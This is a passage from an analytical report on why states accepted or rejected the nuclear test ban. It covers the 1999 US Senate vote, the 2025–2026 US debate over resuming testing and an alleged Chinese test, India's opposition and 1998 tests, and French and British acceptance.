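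### Why the Senate rejected the treaty

The Foreign Relations Committee did not act on the treaty for two years. Then, on 1 October 1999, the Senate agreed to debate it within days and vote soon afterwards. A week before the vote, Spring (1999) made the case against the treaty in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, written for the Heritage Foundation.

Some of Spring's objections had nothing to do with stewardship. He argued that seismic stations could not detect very small tests, and that China and Russia could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council. Tarter's letter to Kyl partly supported the first objection. Tarter expected the planned monitoring network to identify explosions of about one kiloton with high confidence if nobody tried to hide them, but to be less reliable below that. A country could therefore cheat with a useful 500-ton test and have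 some chance of escaping blame.

Spring's main objection did concern the substitute for testing. He predicted that without tests, doubts about reliability would eventually force the United States to withdraw its weapons until none were left. He also doubted that the United States would use its right to leave the test ban, since it virtually never withdrew from arms control agreements. His best example was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which Washington still observed after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Both arguments look weaker now, because the laboratories have gone on certifying the warheads and the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002.

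Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who had held senior national security posts under presidents of both parties, raised a more moderate objection. They wrote to the Senate's leaders that stewardship was not yet mature enough to show whether it could replace testing, and asked them to postpone the vote. Their objection would no longer apply if the programme succeeded, but Schlesinger's still would, because he believed that some loss of confidence was unavoidable under any permanent ban.

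The treaty received 48 votes and needed 67. Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it. Senators judging the technical evidence independently would probably not have split so neatly by party, but party loyalty and technical doubt are hard to separate because most senators had to choose which experts to believe. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000), the debate hardly touched on stewardship, yet the programme was its "subtext". A senior Republican aide said that the science became murky very quickly, and that uncertainty about it turned into distrust and then opposition to the treaty. Reis blamed the defeat on the failure to debate the treaty and Clinton's safeguards as a single package.

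Doubts about the substitute for testing probably lost the treaty some votes, but there is no good evidence that a proven programme would have won it another 19. Schlesinger had predicted the result in *The Wall Street Journal* in July 1993, before the programme had taken shape, writing that no administration would ever find 67 votes for a ban that included low-yield tests.

### Keeping the halt without the treaty

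The treaty's defeat did not lead to new tests. Spring pointed out that Clinton had been legally free to test since India and Pakistan did so in May 1998, 17 months before the vote. After the vote, most members of Congress still publicly supported the moratorium. Barker had told Levin in 1997 that he would recommend resuming regular tests but did not expect that to happen.

Rejecting the treaty while keeping the moratorium was consistent. Withdrawing from the treaty would require six months' notice and a declaration that supreme national interests are at stake, but a president can end a moratorium without either. Relying on an unproven substitute for testing is therefore less risky under a moratorium than under a permanent treaty. In 1999 the quality of the substitute seems to have affected how firmly the United States was willing to commit to not testing, but not whether it tested.

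The episode therefore supports only a weak form of the first explanation, that the substitute made acceptance possible. Many senators doubted stewardship and still did not want tests, which fits better with the view that politics and diplomacy had already settled whether to test.

It offers less support for the idea that Washington wanted the ban mainly to hold others back. Schlesinger agreed that a ban would slow other countries' progress, but he thought this mattered less than it had during the Cold War. He also warned that stewardship might look "too credible" abroad. Other governments suspected the Americans of using superior technology to maintain their own weapons while everyone else's decayed, and France and Russia were pressing for a share of that technology. A senator who cared most about the American lead had reason to welcome such an advantage, but it did not win over the treaty's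 opponents.

The letters leave it unclear whether funding had bought the laboratories' support. Hecker recalled that in 1995 some of his best people were leaving or preparing to leave, and wrote that stewardship had brought back the excitement. Tarter worried most that the money might not last. Yet Hecker also told Kyl, who was sceptical of the treaty, that confidence had fallen, which did not help the president who was funding his laboratory. The funding was not secure either, as the House tried in 1999 to cut $600 million from a programme that cost about $4.5 billion a year.

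### The order to test "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025, on his way to meet President Xi Jinping of China, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War (the Pentagon) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the order was confusing because the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright seemed to rule out explosive tests when he said of the planned tests that "these are not nuclear explosions".

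State Department officials suggested the opposite in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva on 6 February that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the United States "will return to testing", as AFP's *US will match Chinese low-yield N-tests* (2026) reported.

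Neither official said how large the American tests would be. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, their size would depend on which foreign tests the United States wanted to match. American tests might reach the equivalent of two kilograms of TNT if they matched experiments just above the zero-yield line, but ten tons or more, at least 5,000 times as much, if they matched the explosion that DiNanno accused China of conducting.

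*Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) cites an internal NNSA planning document that set the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out Trump's directive. No American nuclear explosion had been reported by early December 2026. On 30 September, the NNSA set off a large underground blast in Nevada using chemical explosive. According to NNSA (2026), the blast was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links it to the concealment method China is accused of using.

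The administration was also negotiating. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of quiet talks with Beijing. By October, American officials were pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

### What the seismic stations recorded

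DiNanno said in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) called this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext for its own tests. The State Department has also asserted for years that some Russian activities broke the zero-yield standard, which Russia denies.

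DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling" them. Setting off a bomb in a large cavity, rather than packed tightly into rock, lowers the pressure on the cavity walls and weakens the seismic waves. The best result on record in salt made a test look 70 times smaller than it was. The National Research Council's 2012 study gave an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for hard rock, such as the granite at China's test site at Lop Nur.

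The signal on 22 June had a magnitude of about 2.75. Yeaw took this to mean a yield of ten tons if China had used an ordinary tightly packed shaft. If China had fully decoupled the explosion in rock, the true yield would have been 20 to 40 times as large, or 200 to 400 tons. That would match DiNanno's "hundreds of tons", but the calculation assumes, rather than shows, that the event was a decoupled nuclear explosion.

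Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, reported that its own stations had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. He said its stations could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons and above, and that these events were far too small for anyone to establish their cause from the network's data alone.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the types of waves in the signal. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, which mostly produces compressional waves. An earthquake occurs when rock slips sideways along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves. This signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion's would. But an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion.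 He has indicated that he also relied on evidence beyond the seismic signal, which outsiders cannot check.

The table combines these detection limits with the National Research Council's 2012 judgements about what a country could learn from small tests, as reported by Liang and the Hoover Institution.

| Yield | What a country could learn | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Just above zero | Some safety questions, some problems in the codes, and whether certain simple fission designs work | Seismic stations would probably miss it |
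| 1 to 100 tons | Part of what it needs to check its codes, and how to build low-yield weapons | Stations may detect it at a known test site but be unable to identify it |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | How to improve implosion designs, and whether a compact weapon works | Good above about 500 tons, unless the explosion is decoupled |
| Several kilotons | What it needs for new strategic weapons unlike any it has tested | High, unless the explosion is decoupled |

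Inspectors at Lop Nur might have settled the matter if they had arrived soon after the event. The Arms Control Association noted in October 2026 that the treaty allows short-notice inspections only once it enters into force. The Senate's 1999 vote is one reason it has not. Opponents who rejected the treaty partly because small tests were hard to verify therefore also helped prevent inspections of places where such tests might occur.

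### Who would gain from new tests

According to the Hoover Institution, no American official has argued that the United States needs to test for technical reasons, only that it should have equality with Russia and China. The main reply is that the three countries would not benefit equally from equal testing.

A country learns most from a nuclear test when it has little other information. Ten more tests would enlarge China's record of 45 by 22 per cent, but the American record by less than 1 per cent. Counting tests is a crude measure because a well-instrumented modern test could be worth several old ones, but that would be true for China as well. The National Research Council similarly thought that the smallest tests could be of some use to Russia in maintaining its weapons but of limited value to the United States, which has better tools.

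Supporters often add that the United States has better computers, but LineShine's lead over El Capitan has weakened that point. Their argument also depends on other countries testing if the United States does. The specialists Losey consulted expected this, and President Putin has said that Russia would answer an American test with one of its own. Rivals now have to keep any tests small enough to hide. If testing resumed, they could openly conduct the multi-kiloton tests they would need for unfamiliar strategic weapons.

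Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, replies that America's rivals have been gaining from hidden tests for decades. He quotes Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister for atomic energy, who wrote that hydronuclear experiments were far more useful for weapons development than subcritical ones. He also cites a CNN report that American officials believe China's 2020 test was part of an effort to develop missiles carrying several small warheads, as well as low-yield weapons for use closer to home. He argues that tests with yields of hundreds of tons could help China with both.

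If China has tested at yields of hundreds of tons, Schneider is right that it has probably learned something important. But he treats the 2020 event as an established nuclear test, and the public evidence does not establish that it was one. He also needs to explain how American tests would help, since they would not take away anything China has learned and would make it easier for China to test at higher yields. The United States could learn from a test whether a refurbished primary still works, as Tarter acknowledged in 1997, but the laboratory directors and the military do not say that they need this information now.

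Mutual inspection is another way to seek equality. In 2023 the head of the NNSA suggested that the United States, Russia and China could take radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that they were in fact subcritical. If China accepted this, it would address Schneider's complaint without giving anyone new test data. The site visits under discussion in October 2026 might be a step towards such inspections.

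### Why a good substitute was not enough in 2025

The substitute was much better in 2025 than in 1999, yet no president since 1992 had come closer to resuming tests. Under the first explanation, acceptance should weaken when confidence in the warheads falls. Here it weakened while the directors and the military still reported high confidence, so a good substitute is not enough to keep a leader committed to a ban.

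The inequality at the start of the report allows for this, because the leader's decision also depends on how much it values its rivals' restraint. In the invented example, the leader gave up 35 (20 in lost testing and 15 for the programme) to gain 40 from its rivals' restraint. If it came to believe that its rivals were cheating, it might value their restraint at only 30. A leader deciding for the first time would then refuse the ban, even though its substitute for testing was as good as before.

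A leader that has already built its substitute for testing may decide differently. The United States would keep paying for stewardship even if it tested, so the 15 that stewardship costs is no longer a reason to leave the ban. It loses only 20 by not testing, which is less than the 30 it gains from its rivals' restraint, and it should stay until that restraint is worth less than 20. Having the substitute lets the leader tolerate more cheating, though it does not guarantee that the leader will stay. This would help to explain why the United States had still not tested more than a year after Trump's order. Slow preparation is another possible reason. Tarter estimated in 1997 that resuming testing would take two to three years.

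The United States is also still investing in the substitute for nuclear testing. *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted by nuclear-news, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque where, by the end of the decade, weapons parts are supposed to undergo some of the stresses of a nuclear blast.

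The 2025–2026 dispute most favours the third of the four explanations, that the ban is valuable because it holds other countries back. Trump justified his order by saying that the ban no longer did this, and his critics defend the moratorium mainly by disputing that claim. The dispute is evidence about why Americans value the ban now, when China's arsenal is growing quickly, but only weak evidence about Clinton's motives in 1995.

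The dispute does little to show whether the laboratories were paid to agree. They could have used Trump's order to ask for tests, but they have not done so publicly. That could be because they believe in stewardship or because they don't want to endanger a programme that funds them generously.

Diplomacy and Congress, which did the most to stop testing in the 1990s, now restrain a president less. The Arms Control Association expects strong opposition in Congress to any new test, but Trump could order one without repealing a law or giving notice of withdrawal from a treaty.

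## India: a state without the substitute, 1994–1998

India co-sponsored the 1993 UN resolution that called for negotiations on a comprehensive test ban, but in August 1996 it vetoed the resulting treaty text. It had exploded only one nuclear device, in 1974, and had nothing like the American stewardship programme. If a good substitute for testing helped the United States accept the ban, the lack of one might help explain why India refused.

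### From sponsor to opponent

Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on testing in April 1954. Countries had conducted fewer than 65 tests by then, according to *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper the Government of India put before parliament in May 1998. By the time the treaty opened for signature, they had conducted more than 2,000.

*India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) found that India was still enthusiastic about the treaty when talks began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus. Indian diplomats focused on technical matters, such as how small an explosion the treaty would ban, and linked the treaty only vaguely to disarmament. They even suggested that it should include all the "key" countries, which plainly included India.

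Arundhati Ghose, who led the Indian delegation in 1996, later gave a less idealistic account of this support. In a speech to Indian scientists, *India and the CTBT negotiations* (Ghose 2015), she recalled that India had lost its Soviet ally and needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, which the United States could have blocked. The Indian strategist Bharat Karnad has claimed that India backed the talks as part of a deal with Washington. Ghose thought it more likely that the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, was "buying time" to test. That is her inference, but it fits with other evidence she cites. In 1994 a committee of former heads of India's atomic energy programme recommended that the government either approve tests or keep the option open.

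India's position hardened after the NPT extension of May 1995. India had never joined the NPT, which recognises only five nuclear powers, and it objected that the extension let those five keep their weapons indefinitely. China tested within days and France later that year. According to Ghose, instructions came "from the highest level" in mid-1995 to signal growing opposition to the test ban. Indian scientists and security officials feared that the treaty would close India's option to test. Several countries noticed maintenance work on the shafts at Pokhran, India's desert test site, and suspected that India was about to test. American representatives warned of dire consequences.

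The treaty was also unpopular with Indian voters, who elected a new parliament in the spring of 1996. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) then led a government that lasted 13 days. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*, a page on a private website, he authorised tests but cancelled them after engineers had placed devices in the shafts. Mistry argues that the next government, a weak coalition, gained support by opposing the treaty. On 20 June, Ghose told the conference that India would not sign.

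### A timetable for disarmament

India wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons "within a time-bound framework", but they refused to include any such commitment. Outlook's *India spells out its terms* reported that John Holum, the head of the American arms control agency, told the conference that the threat to the test ban "masquerades as even deeper devotion to arms control".

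*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a former Greenpeace campaigner who followed the talks in Geneva, reports that many other delegations also suspected India of preparing an excuse not to sign. In late June, 13 developing countries tried to strengthen the treaty's language on disarmament. They needed India's help to have any hope of persuading the nuclear powers, but India seemed unwilling to work with them.

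Indian officials gave inconsistent accounts of what they had asked for. On 30 August 1996 their ambassador to the UN, Prakash Shah, told reporters that India had wanted only a commitment in the preamble, with no date, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). Ten days later he told the General Assembly that the commitment would mean something only in the operative part of the treaty, because states had ignored preambles in the past. Still, India had presented a disarmament plan to the UN in 1988, long before it needed a reason to reject a test ban. In August 1996, 28 countries at the conference also backed a phased programme of their own.

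### The word "explosion"

India also objected that the draft treaty banned only explosions. The Indian magazine Outlook quoted Ghose's complaint that it was only a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty". In January 1996 she said the treaty must leave no loophole for weapons development, "either explosive based or non-explosive based" (United Nations, *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). India wanted the word "explosion" deleted so that the ban would cover all nuclear weapon tests, including laboratory tests and simulation.

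The disputed wording came from Australia, which had adapted it from the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, suggested alternatives, and Ghose's delegation proposed them as amendments. At the Americans' request, the delegation also arranged for them to discuss subcritical tests with Chidambaram. India had some support at first. In June 1995 Indonesia had proposed a ban on all nuclear weapon tests, and when it dropped the proposal in February 1996, Iran revived it. In the end every delegation except India's accepted the Australian wording. As a gesture to the critics, negotiators changed the article's title from "Scope" to "Basic Obligations", which implied that states could add obligations later.

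Shah stated the objection most fully at the UN General Assembly on 9 September 1996 (*General Assembly Official Records, Fiftieth Session, 123rd plenary meeting*, 1996). He said that explosions were the only way to test a weapon when Nehru made his proposal, but that the nuclear powers had since acquired subcritical testing, laser ignition and computer simulation "using extensive data from previous explosive testing". He warned that these methods could lead to a new generation of weapons without explosions. A year earlier, India had told the Assembly that the nuclear powers accepted a ban "only after acquiring the know-how to develop and refine their arsenals" without tests.

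India was right that simulation depended on data from past tests, but it overestimated what the United States could already do with simulation, because the American laboratories had not yet built most of their new machines.

India's proposal would also have been hard to verify. Seismic stations can detect an explosion but not a computer calculation in a weapons laboratory. Mexico's ambassador told the Assembly that his government would have preferred a ban on all kinds of tests but understood that it would have been "difficult, if not impossible, to verify". Shah's speech did not explain how inspectors could enforce such a ban.

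### Forty-four ratifications

Treaties usually take effect once an agreed number of countries have ratified them. The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons required ratification by any 65 countries. Sweden's early draft of the test ban required ratification by 40, including the five recognised nuclear powers.

Britain, Russia and China wanted the rule to cover India, Israel and Pakistan as well. Britain's ambassador argued that the chemical weapons formula "would provide no guarantee of adherence" by the countries that mattered most. Johnson considers this a mistake, because the NPT took effect in 1970 without France and China, and both joined in 1992. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, defended the stricter rule by arguing that the security interests of the eight nuclear-capable states were interlocked. If one kept the right to test, he said, the others would too.

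On 20 June, Ghose announced that India would not sign and rejected any wording that would affect its right to decide for itself. The same day, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, offered a four-stage compromise to prevent a permanent Indian veto. Britain and Russia rejected it at once. India withdrew its seismic stations from the planned monitoring network on 26 June. Two days later, Ramaker issued a revised text that required ratification by 44 named states, including India.

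India's foreign minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, told parliament that the negotiators had introduced this rule suddenly, after India had announced its refusal (Gujral, *Statement re*, 1996). His complaint was only partly fair. The draft of 28 May already contained a binding condition, and Ghose had objected to it, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). But Gujral was right that the negotiators adopted the final list knowing India would not sign.

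Shah called the rule "implied coercion". According to Mistry, Indian officials objected because they feared that other countries might impose sanctions if India did not ratify, thought the rule violated India's sovereignty, and resented a late change to the inspection rules for China after hearing that any amendment would unravel the text. India proposed using the chemical weapons formula instead, which would have let the treaty take effect without India. Akram remarked that this was perhaps the first time a country had demanded an amendment to a treaty so that it could decline to sign it.

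The article made other countries wait for India's ratification, which gave them a strong motive to put pressure on India. It placed no legal obligation on India, and Australia's ambassador in Geneva denied that it was illegal or coercive.

The 44-state rule explains why India blocked the treaty as well as refusing to sign it. Shah told the Assembly that without the rule, India could have stepped aside and let others adopt the text. Ramaker tabled the final version on 14 August, and India vetoed it. India then kept the text out of the committee's report, and on 22 August, with Iran's support, it stopped the conference from sending even that report to New York.

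Australia bypassed the veto by submitting the same text to the General Assembly, which can act without consensus. When the Assembly adopted it on 10 September, only Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against it, and five countries abstained. Ghose declared that India would not sign, "not now, not later". India had failed to stop the treaty from opening for signature, but the rule it objected to gave it what Shah called an "unwanted veto", because the treaty could not take effect without India's consent.

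### How much the simulation objection mattered

In its May 1998 paper, the Indian government told parliament that the "primary reason" for refusing the treaty in 1996 had been to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. It said signing would have limited India's nuclear potential "at an unacceptably low level". The BJP, back in power, had just tested when it wrote this, so it had an interest in presenting the tests as the natural result of earlier policy. But the previous government had said much the same in 1996. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996), which summarises Ghose's speech of 20 June, records her as saying that India could not accept restraints on its capability while other countries kept their weapons. She added that neighbouring states were continuing their weapons programmes, openly or in secret.

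She was more specific in 2015, when she repeated a claim by two American weapons scientists that China had tested a device for Pakistan in 1990. She also said that many scientists in the Department of Atomic Energy, along with the defence establishment, opposed a test ban "in any form". A treaty that also banned simulation would not have satisfied people who held that view. India would still have had the results of only one test and no right to conduct more, and it would also have lost the right to simulate. Such a treaty would have held China back further but would not have removed any Chinese or Pakistani weapons.

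The behaviour of other countries also suggests that the objection was not enough to make a country refuse the treaty. After the vote, Shah told reporters that almost every non-aligned country in the debate had raised the same objections as India, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996). Malaysia's ambassador had complained that the text did not rule out "laboratory testing and simulations". But Malaysia and most of the other critics voted for the treaty. They had no weapons programmes to protect, so they gave up little by accepting the ban, even if it was unfair.

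Pakistan also lacked the means to replace tests with simulation, but it did have a weapons programme. Akram acknowledged that the ban would not be truly comprehensive but thought that ending explosions would still severely constrain the nuclear powers and could stop escalation in South Asia. Pakistan voted for the text but would not sign while India's position remained a threat. It was apparently more concerned about whether India could test than about American computer simulation.

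In the inequality, simulation would reduce the benefit to India of other countries' restraint, because Indian officials expected the nuclear powers, including China, to go on improving their weapons in laboratories. This reasoning hardly applies to Pakistan, because a ban on explosions would have constrained Pakistan about as much as India. Vajpayee later described Pakistan as the neighbour that had attacked India three times in fifty years.

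The objection may still have been sincere. Chidambaram, the chief scientist, worked closely on the wording, and Indian diplomats had raised the matter before they decided to refuse the treaty. Members of parliament gave both reasons at once. In a debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *India's position with regard to Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996), Ramesh Chennithala complained that the United States could test in its laboratories, then said the treaty ignored India's security problem with its nuclear neighbours. But the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to maintain its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996).

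A single case cannot show whether India's objection was a reason or a pretext, because a government that resented an unequal treaty could have made the same speeches as one that simply wanted the bomb. India's security concerns seem to have been the stronger motive, and simulation made it easier for India to defend its refusal in terms other countries respected. The same freedom to do laboratory work had helped Clinton win over his laboratories and generals. If negotiators had removed that freedom to please India, they would probably have lost American support and might still not have gained India's.

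Holum gave the Indians some reason to think that the treaty was meant to hold them back. Ghose quotes him as saying that it would "stop countries on the learning curve", although he told her privately that the American focus was on constraining Russia and China. Holum's remarks support the explanation that Washington valued the ban for holding others back, and they do so more directly than Clinton's letter to Yeltsin. The private remark is weaker evidence because Ghose recalled it almost twenty years later.

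### Five explosions in May 1998

The BJP returned to power in March 1998, and this time Vajpayee went through with the tests. India set off three devices at Pokhran on the afternoon of 11 May and two more on 13 May. The yields below come from a joint statement by the Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) and the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which adapted the devices for military use (DAE and DRDO (1998)).

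| Date | Device | Official yield |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Fission | About 12 kilotons |
| 11 May | Thermonuclear | About 43 kilotons |
| 11 May | Low-yield | Less than 1 kiloton |
| 13 May | Two low-yield devices | 0.2 to 0.6 kilotons each |

In a letter to Clinton on 12 May, between the two rounds of explosions, Vajpayee justified the tests by citing China's 1962 attack on India and its help for Pakistan's weapons programme. The text appears in the Acronym Institute's *India Nuclear Tests, 11 & 13 May* (1998). Earlier official briefings had avoided naming any threat, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. Pakistan responded with its own tests before the end of the month.

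Vajpayee's government also gave a technical reason for testing. According to the Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998), the government expected the first three explosions to carry its scientists "towards a sound computer simulation capability", supported by subcritical experiments if necessary. It said it had carried out the last two "to generate additional data for improved computer simulation of designs" and to gain the ability to conduct subcritical experiments. The statement of 11 May also repeated India's support for a treaty that would ban such experiments. India was acquiring the capability it had wanted other countries to give up, though it could consistently say it would do the same if they did.

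### The disputed thermonuclear device

The test of the thermonuclear device mattered most to India's claim to have mastered modern weapons, and scientists still dispute its yield. Chidambaram told reporters that the device's fission trigger was equivalent to the separate fission device. On the official figures, the trigger therefore supplied about 12 kilotons and the second stage the other 31. If the second stage had failed completely, the three explosions on 11 May would have produced about 24 kilotons instead of about 55.

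Some seismologists outside India estimated a total yield well below the official one. Seismic magnitude is a poor guide to the yield here because it rises slowly with the size of an explosion. By a common rule, ten times the yield adds about 0.75 to the magnitude, so a 55-kiloton explosion would register only about a quarter of a unit higher than a 24-kiloton one. Uncertainty about the local rock can change the estimate by at least as much. Chidambaram said that setting off the devices simultaneously had also confused the seismic record. The tests of 13 May barely registered abroad, although the Parliament of Australia's *India's tests* (1999) suggests this may have been because the bombs were in a deep sand dune.

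In August 2009, K. Santhanam, who had led the DRDO's work at the test site, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its intended yield. He argued that India needed more tests and should not rush to sign the treaty. Chidambaram and other atomic energy officials rejected his claim. Santhanam's role in the tests makes his claim hard to dismiss, but Chidambaram's department had designed the device and held the detailed measurements, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without them.

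### Whether testing gave India a substitute

After its tests, India moved closer to signing the treaty than it had been before them. By 27 May the government had announced a voluntary moratorium on underground tests and said it was willing to make it legally binding. It told parliament that India was therefore already meeting the treaty's basic obligation. In September, Vajpayee told the UN that India was prepared to bring talks on joining to a "successful conclusion", to avoid delaying the treaty beyond September 1999.

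This sequence suggests that India tested to acquire a substitute for testing, then stopped because it had one. In a joint statement that supports this reading, the DAE and the DRDO wrote that the five explosions had "significantly enhanced" their ability to simulate new designs and had brought them to the stage of subcritical experiments. When a reporter asked Chidambaram whether India could now develop weapons within the limits of the treaty, he declined to comment.

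India probably had not acquired much of a substitute for testing in three days. It could now check its codes against six explosions, including the one in 1974, while the United States had conducted more than a thousand tests. Only one of the six involved a thermonuclear device, so India had at most one successful example from which to predict the behaviour of larger weapons, and none if Santhanam was right. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the head of the DRDO, said that when other countries refused to sell India a supercomputer, its engineers built their own. That may have solved part of the computing problem, but it did not give India more test results.

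Officials also had reasons to exaggerate. The tests had angered other governments, and officials wanted to stop testing without appearing to have given in. They could do that by announcing that the scientists had all the data they needed.

India's moratorium does not prove that it had a substitute for testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose that before May 1998 testing was worth 100 to India, laboratory work could replace a tenth of that value, and stopping would bring diplomatic and economic benefits worth 40. Ignoring the cost of the laboratories, India would lose 90 and gain 40 by accepting a ban, so it would refuse. After it had proved its basic designs, further testing might be worth only 40. Even if simulation still replaced only a tenth of that value, India would now lose 36 and gain 40 by stopping. If the tests had also improved simulation enough to replace half the value,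 it would lose only 20. India would stop in either case, so its decision does not show how good the simulation had become.

If India had refused the treaty mainly because it lacked a substitute for testing, it should have joined once it believed it had one. Its offer of September 1998 was a step toward joining, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, which weakened the case for pressing India to sign. India has not tested since 1998 and still has not signed.

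## How the other nuclear powers came to accept the ban

Other nuclear states besides India lacked an American-style substitute for testing. In 1996 France had barely begun its simulation programme, Russian weapons scientists were short of fast computers, and China had no known equivalent of stockpile stewardship. Yet all three signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, as did Britain.

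### France: six explosions, then simulation

President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992. Rebecca Johnson suspects he expected the other nuclear powers to keep testing, so that France could take credit for the pause and resume when it was ready. Then the United States stopped too, which made it awkward for France to start again. In Geneva, French diplomats put off the main decisions until after the presidential election of May 1995. They wanted the treaty to allow explosions of 100 to 300 tons, and they insisted that France be able to maintain its deterrent by technical means, including "the acquisition of simulation capabilities".

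The new president, Jacques Chirac, had opposed a test ban since at least 1992. In early June 1995, a panel of military experts told him that scientists needed more tests before they could rely on simulation to modernise the French arsenal (Los Angeles Times, 1995). The panel wanted laboratory substitutes to be ready by 2002. On 13 June, Chirac announced that France would conduct up to eight nuclear explosions in the Pacific.

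The French atomic energy commission (CEA) still gives this reason in *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026), which says that France considered a last series of tests indispensable before it could switch permanently to simulation. The French physicist Bernas, in *Hope in Pandora's Box* (1995), described the official purpose of the tests as obtaining "fitting parameters" for the simulations, much the same as the adjustable numbers that American designers call knobs. He opposed the tests because he thought the real aim was to design new weapons under the ban.

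The United States offered France another way to improve its simulations. At the White House briefing on 11 August 1995, Robert Bell told a reporter that Washington had offered to share its computer simulations so that France would not have to test. A spokesman for Chirac had denied this days earlier, and Bell could not explain the contradiction. He said the two countries already cooperated on nuclear matters, and that further work would help keep existing weapons reliable but would not extend to new types.

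Chirac called his decision to test irrevocable. American simulations probably could not have fully replaced the tests anyway, since only French tests could show how French warheads behaved.

The protests were much larger than the French government had expected. According to Rebecca Johnson, shoppers boycotted French goods in Germany, Japan, Scandinavia and Australasia, and television stations showed people pouring French wine down drains. On 10 August, before the first explosion, France dropped its demand for small tests and accepted zero yield. Chirac later claimed that France had been the first country to propose zero. France announced its decision a day before Clinton, but for the previous year and a half it had wanted a far higher limit than the American limit of four pounds.

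France carried out six of the eight tests. The last, in January 1996, had a yield of 120 kilotons, according to the CTBTO. Chirac then ended French testing for good and said the series had given France a reliable and modern defence for the long term. Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage almost certainly outweighed the military gain.

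France's simulation programme formally began when the tests ended. CEA's *La mise en œuvre du TICE par la France* (2026) describes it as a combination of weapons physics, supercomputers and laboratory experiments, some at the Laser Mégajoule. Like the United States, France had therefore accepted the ban based on a plan, but only after collecting more test data to make the plan workable. This is the best evidence from outside the United States that a government's acceptance depended on a substitute for testing. Chirac may also have wanted to show French independence, as The Independent suggested at the time, but a single test would have been enough to do that.

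### Britain: no test site of its own

Britain had tested its nuclear weapons at the American site in Nevada since 1962. When Congress imposed the moratorium in 1992, Britain already had a device in a shaft there and planned at least two more tests. The British defence ministry and weapons laboratories lobbied hard in Washington to have the moratorium lifted. They failed, and Britain had to finish the warhead for its Trident submarine missiles without the tests.

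British negotiators then tried to keep some testing legal by exempting explosions of up to about 45 kilograms and allowing occasional larger tests of a weapon's safety in "exceptional circumstances". France supported the proposal on safety tests, but the other nuclear powers did not, and Britain withdrew it in April 1995. A defence minister, Jonathan Aitken, had already told parliament in June 1994 that Britain now aimed "to use and develop alternative technologies".

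Clinton's choice of a zero-yield ban led Britain to accept one too. American officials told the British government of the decision shortly before the announcement, and according to Rebecca Johnson, officials at the British defence ministry were furious. In September 1995 the British ambassador in Geneva, Michael Weston, accepted a ban on any release of nuclear energy in a weapon test, "no matter how small". He attached the same conditions as Clinton had.

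Britain had some capacity for simulation and close ties to the American laboratories, but its decision to accept the ban is weak evidence of how much these mattered. Britain had wanted to go on testing but had nowhere to do it, so it gave up very little by accepting the ban, however good or bad its substitute for testing was.

### Russia: zero yield without the computers

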